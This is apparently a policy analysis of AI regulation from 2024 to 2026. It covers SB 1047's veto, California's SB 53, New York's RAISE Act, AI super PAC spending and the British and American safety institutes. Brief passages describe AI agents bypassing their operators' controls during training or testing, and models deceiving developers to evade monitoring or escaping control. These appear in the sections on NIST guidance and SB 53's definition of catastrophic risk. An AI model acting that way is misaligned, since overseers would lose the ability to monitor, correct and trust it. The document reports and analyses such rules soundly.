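In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. The debate over the bill explicitly addressed the stakes of AGI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators, opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction.

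The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely
- write, publish and follow a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
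- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general
- keep back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

SB 1047 defined critical harm as either mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Several of the bill's duties began before training, so unlike the EU's rules, it would have covered models that a company had not yet released.

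The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), Elon Musk. The California Chamber of Commerce, trade associations, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, along with investors and academics who worked on open models. AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI opposed the bill only fifteen months after Sam Altman told the Senate that regulation was essential.

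Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only with changes, and Wiener accepted several of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain.

| Provision | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" to avoid it |
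| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A board, with no division |
| Audits | By state-accredited auditors from 2028 | By independent auditors from 2026 |
| When adapting a covered model makes a company its developer | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost over $10 million |

Most of these changes eased the burden on companies, though the audits would have started two years earlier. Opposition in the state Senate grew anyway. Senators passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May and the milder one by 30 to 9 in August. Publicity may have given senators a reason to oppose the bill, although some may simply have learned more about it.

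Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be justified, but only if it was based on evidence.

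Newsom had a point that smaller models can also be dangerous, and the EU's computing threshold has a similar weakness. But that is a reason for a wider law, and regulating models by how they are used would miss harm that a model does before release. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom may also have been worried about California's economy, though he stressed this less. He mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, and eight Democratic members of Congress had warned him about the bill's economic effects.

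SB 1047 is evidence against the strong claim that elite attention to the stakes of AGI is enough to produce AI laws. California legislators heard warnings about extinction and passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it even though he accepted the need to act before a catastrophe. The case better fits the claim that AI laws need public attention to overcome industry opposition, because few voters ranked AI as a high priority and Newsom risked little by siding with the companies.

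### The arguments against AI rules

Opponents of AI rules often answered warnings by redefining the issue, a tactic political scientists call counter-framing. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign by IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign presented AI as a business opportunity that strict rules would hand to China. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by AI in 2023, told Politico that he now needed to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Lobbying may have changed his mind, or he may have noticed that the harms he feared had not yet happened.

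According to the **regulatory capture** argument, large developers exaggerate the danger so that governments will burden their smaller rivals. Callander's chapter describes how capture could happen. The first companies in a market lobby for standards that favour their own technology, later entrants copy them to be safe, and other approaches go unexplored. The argument is a serious objection to the licences that Altman proposed in 2023, but it fits SB 1047 poorly, since the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train and several of the largest companies fought it. The AI Now Institute complains instead that Anthropic and the data company Scale AI helped to set the safety institutes' testing standards. That is a reason to keep companies further from rule-making, but not to have fewer rules.

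Critics call people who fear catastrophe "doomers" or "decels", and point to the wealthy foundations that fund them. That funding deserves scrutiny, as the companies' funding does, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. A better criticism is that some advocates claimed too much too early. Leicht (2024) says in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates gave officials an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the risk at the time was limited. Leicht was writing about the models of 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 a series of AI-enabled hacks had made warnings about cyberattacks harder to dismiss as speculation.

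Some opponents said SB 1047 would end the open-source release of models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The committee replied in its analysis that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. That answered the "kill switch" objection, but the bill would still have required developers to test whether other people could modify a model to cause critical harm. Opponents were right that this duty would have burdened open developers most, because a company cannot take back weights it has published. Supporters could reply that the duty is justified because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

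A rule that binds only American companies could help Chinese ones catch up, and the risk grows with the cost of compliance. Companies that spent over $100 million on training could probably have afforded SB 1047's audits and protocols, but a long pause in training would pose a greater risk. China also imposed binding rules on its own chatbot providers in 2023. Nvidia belonged to the coalition that warned about losing to China, but it lobbied against limits on selling its chips there.

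### Attempts to block state laws

After Newsom's veto, opponents of state AI rules turned to preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

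The provision needed a link to the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal money for broadband. State attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and child-safety groups objected. Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians, agreed on a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

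The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once the deal had collapsed, and Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle, saying only that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked the states. Still, a measure that companies wanted passed the House while few people were watching, and failed after organised groups drew attention to it. Most of these groups talked about children, artists and states' rights, and the stakes of AGI had little to do with the result.

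Republican leaders tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. The order also threatened some of those states' broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules in place.

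A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could work only through lawsuits, lost money and the fear of both. Companies reasonably argue that fifty different sets of AI rules would be costly, especially for small firms. But the 2025 provision would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, describes preemption as still a key dispute between the AI industry's two political networks in November 2026.

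### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Truthdig found about $125.8 million in contributions to the group by 29 October 2026, almost all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

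Public First, which wants stricter safeguards, followed a few months later. Its nonprofit arm had more than $50 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, and the law does not require it to name the others.

The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

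| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total from a tracker, which counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals may differ because the networks also pay for issue advertising and state races.

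Most of the money went into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of official filings for The Intercept, put the two networks' primary spending at $50.7 million and found that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to a summary of the analysis in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Less than a third of that $7.4 million had gone to competitive seats, although Leading the Future still had $34 million left.

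The watchdog groups that Sledge interviewed think the networks retreated because the public had turned against AI and data centres. That may be part of the reason, but there are more ordinary explanations. Leading the Future said its money could do most in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) describes a habit of giving small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and improves a PAC's record. The 41 wins out of 48 are therefore weak evidence that the spending persuaded voters.

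More than $21 million of the primary spending was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known, but in June he lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan by about four points. The governor and a $10 million super PAC linked to Michael Bloomberg backed the winner, Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

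Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the general election, PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat that her party had expected to hold. Her loss is weak evidence that AI money hurts candidates, because Democrats won across the country that night. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or the pro-regulation network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

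Winning candidates did not always adopt their donors' views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and supported state AI rules. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with help from Public First. A federal AI law would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, so the group can succeed by keeping a minority of senators on its side. Access to members in safe seats may help it do that more than beating a few opponents would.

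The advertisements rarely mentioned AI. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026) found early in the primaries that the two networks' commercials were about other subjects. Both networks apparently thought those subjects would move more voters. Under Culpepper's theory, avoiding AI also made sense for the pro-industry side.

### Whether the opposition would have formed anyway

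Leicht argued in 2024 that the first policy window for AI safety had left the movement worse off in some respects. Proposals aimed at future systems were easy to attack because they imposed costs immediately, while their benefits were not yet visible. Opponents of SB 1047 kept fighting after Wiener made concessions, and Leicht expected them to do better next time because they now knew each other and their best arguments. He preferred to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes and wait for more tangible risks before pushing for binding rules. He accepted that this argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without warning shots.

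Callander's model supports the opposite advice. An industry gains power as it grows, whether or not it feels threatened, so waiting lets it get stronger. The cryptocurrency industry fits this model. It had no debate about extinction, yet its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million in the 2026 midterms, and one of Leading the Future's two leaders used to be Fairshake's spokesman. But regulators had sued crypto companies before Fairshake formed. Firms in both industries seem to have organised against the threat of binding rules, with public alarm mattering mainly because it made that threat more credible.

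The timing also suggests that the industry was reacting to legislation rather than to warnings about AGI. Leading the Future appeared almost three years after ChatGPT, when states were passing AI laws and the attempt to block them had just failed. Its first target was a bill's author, not someone who had signed a statement about extinction. A quiet campaign for the same bill would probably have drawn the same opposition.

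Leicht's prediction that opponents would do better next time has held only in part. They have kept Congress from passing a law that binds developers, but they did not stop California from enacting a narrower successor to SB 1047 a year after the veto, or New York from adopting the RAISE Act. His account fits the smaller opponents better than the large ones. Start-ups and open-source academics had less reason than Google or Meta to follow California legislation, and they joined the opposition only in response to a specific bill.

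## Whether the AI safety institutes lasted, 2023 to 2026

In a 2024 essay, Leicht called the AI safety institutes the main success of the previous two years. He thought the first policy window would have been better used to fund the institutes and write them into law than to push for binding rules. He argued that companies had little reason to fight a new research body, and that most complaints were about particular tasks governments gave it. An institute could also build a reputation, so that politicians would listen to it when the risks became more concrete and another policy window opened.

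He thought institutes became vulnerable mainly when governments attached them to contentious regulation. The EU had done this by making its AI Office enforce the AI Act, and President Biden had done it by setting up the American institute alongside his executive order.

### What counts as lasting

Because an agency can survive in name only, six tests give a fuller picture than its existence does:

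- legal basis, meaning whether a statute supports the institute or only a decision that a minister can reverse
- budget
- staff, including whether anyone is permanently in charge
- mandate, meaning the risks that the institute is supposed to study
- access to models before companies release them
- published output, which lets outsiders see what the institute has found.

| | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Access before release |
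|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Ministers' decision | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | Over 30 technical staff by May 2024 | Voluntary |
| UK, late 2026 | Unchanged | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Over 100 technical experts | Voluntary, and in doubt in September |
| US, 2023 | Commerce Department's decision | Up to $10 million for 2024 | First director appointed in February 2024 | Voluntary, under agreements of August 2024 |
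| US, late 2026 | Unchanged | $10 million a year | No permanent director | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office, 2024 | Commission decision, then the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | 140 planned | No right of access |
| EU AI Office, late 2026 | AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | No right of access |

The British figure for 2026 is an estimate. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

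Neither the EU nor the British and American institutes can require companies to let them test a model before its release. The EU's power to evaluate a model begins only when a company puts it on the market, and the two institutes depend on agreements that companies can end.

### Britain: a new name and more money

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute Rishi Sunak founded. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its original mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and its planned research included social harms such as bias. Kyle said it would now focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In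 a statement ten days later, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that Britain could not get the growth it wanted from AI without reducing the risks.

The renaming changed little for people worried about AGI, because the institute kept studying how humans might lose control of AI. In July 2025, a junior minister still described its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). People worried about discrimination lost more, since no other British body tests the leading models on the same scale.

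The institute has grown since then. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical experts. Later that month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million more for it and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. The companies may therefore contribute more to the lab than the government does, at least on paper, while the institute is supposed to judge their models independently.

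It also still publishes its findings, including some that are awkward for developers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs in September that the institute had tested how long a cyber task the leading models could reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well above the trend.

Access to new models has been less secure. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Politico reported, citing two anonymous people, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. In a letter that month, quoted in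 The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute confirmed only that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear how much access Britain had lost or regained. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

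In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the same weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the two disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed the lack of a statutory power of access among ten gaps in British AI law. In September, the committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), had also complained about the institute's openness, writing that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

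In his October speech Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws protecting child workers had failed for lack of enforcement. The comparison better supports the committee's side, because the 1833 law let its inspectors enter mills without the owner's permission. There were only four of them, and the institute has many more experts, but it has no such power.

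### The United States: what outlived Biden's order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. Companies no longer had to report on their largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

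Other parts of the order survived in some form.

- **Government use of AI.** In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions to federal agencies, but kept their chief AI officers and a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.
- **Computing for researchers.** The National Science Foundation kept running a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power and data.
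- **Synthetic DNA.** In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace, rather than abolish, a Biden-era framework for screening orders of genetic material that someone could use to make a pathogen.
- **Model testing.** The AI Safety Institute stayed open. The Commerce Department had created it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the order itself had not established it.

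The part of the order that disappeared was the one placing duties on AI developers. This looks like the erosion that Culpepper's theory predicts, but a simpler explanation is that the reporting duty depended entirely on a president's instruction, and the new president had campaigned on revoking it.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its earlier mission had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Lutnick narrowed this to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked the centre to evaluate foreign AI systems and to defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. That September it published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

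One of the institute's functions continued almost unchanged from Biden to Trump. A national security memorandum of October 2024 had made the institute the main government contact for companies that wanted voluntary testing, and Lutnick gave the centre the same role.

The centre was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and the order changes no statute. The renaming therefore did not alter the centre's task. The order did start a 60-day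 process to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a new definition could affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards.

The Associated Press reported that the government had hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting as director in November. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million, the same as in 2024, although the companies it tests had since multiplied their spending.

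Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This claim needs more caution than the missing director or the missing reports, because both sources were anonymous and had left government. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that companies dislike, while others think closer ties could bring the centre money and influence.

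The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it released ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It wrote them with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. The centre can still advise companies, but the public learns less than before about how particular models behave.

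### The EU and two smaller institutes

The European Commission created its AI Office by an administrative decision in early 2024, and the AI Act then gave the office duties that no commissioner can cancel alone. The office has done best of the three on the legal test, but its main weakness is its small evaluation unit.

South Korea and Canada both opened institutes in November 2024. South Korea provided for its institute in a framework law on AI that took effect in January 2026. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years but did not establish it by statute. Both institutes are far from the companies that build the most advanced models, so neither has had to defend its access or findings as the British and American bodies have.

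### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley moved away from its focus on safety. At Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, but safety still came first. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks naming the risks they would consider intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair.

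France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

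India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about access to AI, skills and economic development. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed its declaration. It committed them to very little, which made it easier to sign than the Paris text.

The summits changed subject largely because of who hosted them. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. The summits have no treaty or permanent staff to hold them to their original purpose. The institutes' network, which has staff and a technical job, changed less. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. They dropped the word "safety", as the British and Americans had done with their own institutes' names, but kept testing models together.

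Britain now wants to return to the original subject through the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. He has offered the expertise of Britain's AI institute to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The American position is a considerable obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

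### Leicht's prediction, two years on

Leicht was right in the narrowest sense, since every institute he was writing about still exists. Whether institutes have lasted better than early rules is less clear. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months and California's SB 1047 never took effect, but China's generative AI measures and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are still in force. The ones that survived were harder for one person to undo. A president could cancel an executive order on his first day, but no one person could undo the EU's law or its AI Office that easily.

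His exception for institutes tied to regulation has held up worse. On his account, the EU AI Office should have been among the most exposed, since it enforces the most contentious AI law in the West, yet that law also gives the office its powers. The American centre fits his account better, because it lost its name, its first director and part of its mandate soon after Biden's order was revoked. But it had no power over companies for them to resent, and OpenAI publicly asked the government to give it more money and support. The new administration disliked the idea of AI safety and would probably have changed the institute even if Biden had founded it separately from the order.

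His third claim, that an established institute would have influence when the next window opened, has some support in Britain. On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

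The letter cannot have been the main cause of all this. Narayan had said seven weeks earlier that AI would be a central theme of Britain's G20 presidency. The week before the letter, a cyberattack had knocked some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline, and Burnham believes AI tools made the attack possible. He had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked the institute to publish its letter, which suggests that he wanted an authoritative source for a warning he already meant to give. Such a source is still useful to a prime minister, and providing one is roughly the role Leicht had in mind for the institute. But so far the institute's standing has led to a committee and a diplomatic plan, not to legal power over developers.

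### Why some institutes did better than others

Whether an institute has a statute explains whether it has power over companies, but is a poor guide to how much money and staff it has. The British institute has grown for three years without a statute. Congress considered bills in 2024 to write the American institute into law and passed none, but the institute survived in reduced form.

The British and American bodies probably stayed open in 2025 partly because they were useful to the security agencies. By then "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, and ministers in London were talking mostly about growth. In March 2026 Narayan told MPs that the British institute worked with the national security community (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the American centre's latest guidance has the National Security Agency's name on it. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a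 law institute in New York, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The security agencies' support has not brought the American centre a larger budget either.

Political backing fits the difference between the two countries better. Three British prime ministers from two parties have supported the institute. Henry de Zoete, who led Sunak's work on the Bletchley summit, now runs the institute under Labour. Nobody with comparable influence in Washington championed the centre, and it could not keep a director. This explanation is partly circular, since the main evidence that Britain's leaders valued the institute is that they funded it. But the two governments' incentives also differ. None of the big independent developers is based in Britain, so testing puts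 little burden on British companies and gives the government a say in a technology that it mostly imports. An American president who sees AI as a race with China has more reason to regard testing as a burden on his own side.

Renewed public attention came too late to explain why the institutes survived. British ministers renamed their institute and funded it again in 2025, when few voters ranked AI as a priority, though the alarm of 2026 may account for the extra £120 million. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast the issue's salience had grown since he took office in July. Americans also grew more anxious over the same months. The US government responded with a voluntary accord with the companies and a task force run by the head of national intelligence, while its testing centre had no permanent director and published no reports on the models that people were worried about.

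## State and national laws passed while voters ranked AI low, 2024 to mid-2026

Neither Britain nor the United States gave its testing institute legal power over AI developers. But between December 2024 and July 2026, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws that place duties on companies building the most advanced models. These laws directly test the opposition version of the claim, that rules AI developers fight need public attention to pass.

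### How voters ranked AI

AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. The ranking is undated, but the dated surveys in the presentation ran from December 2025 to March 2026. Blue Rose also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, so voters probably cared even less about it when California's law passed in September 2025. In The Argument's poll of June 2026, a month before the Illinois law, only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

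The ranking may understate how much AI matters to voters. In the same presentation, 79% worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and 69% thought AI more intelligent than people would be mostly harmful. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one problem. If so, a list that separates them will rank AI too low. The figures are also national, and Californians may care more than other Americans because so many AI companies are based there.

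South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Few Korean voters were likely thinking about AI regulation that month.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate the largest models. They reported in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, put some of their recommendations into SB 53, which until then had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

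The strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, these companies must:

- publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments
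- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers.

Companies below the revenue threshold that train equally large models only have to publish basic information about them. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from companies above the revenue threshold, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would apparently face no fine under this law.

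SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has increased. SB 53 doesn't mention AGI or extinction, but it is a binding law aimed partly at loss of control.

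It asks much less of companies than its predecessor would have.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one that includes tests for dangerous abilities | Write, publish and follow one, with the standards left to the company |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Company must not release them | No ban |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut a model down completely | No duty |
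| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum penalty | If a violation causes harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been over $10 million for any of them, at least ten times the limit in SB 53. SB 53 is more explicit than SB 1047 about models evading human control, which it lists as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

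Wiener removed several duties from SB 53 in the last weeks before the final vote. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, lists amendments that dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies send their assessments of internal models to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. Staff called the result "much narrower" than SB 1047.

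Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee that he had negotiated the changes with Newsom's administration and others (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The bill's sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported it, writing that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did and would keep competition from pushing them to do less. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still wanted amendments. They argued that a revenue threshold left out small companies that could build dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek, and that a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork mistake. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size.

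Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for them. The platforms may have let their trade associations argue for them, but in 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047.

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before Wiener added the duties on developers. The final vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

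### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators started with a stricter bill and initially kept more of it. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, whose first draft dates from 27 March 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The version that passed in June had two Republican senators among its co-sponsors (New York State Senate, amended *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Gounardes then introduced a replacement that carried out a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

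| | March 2025 draft | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
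| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

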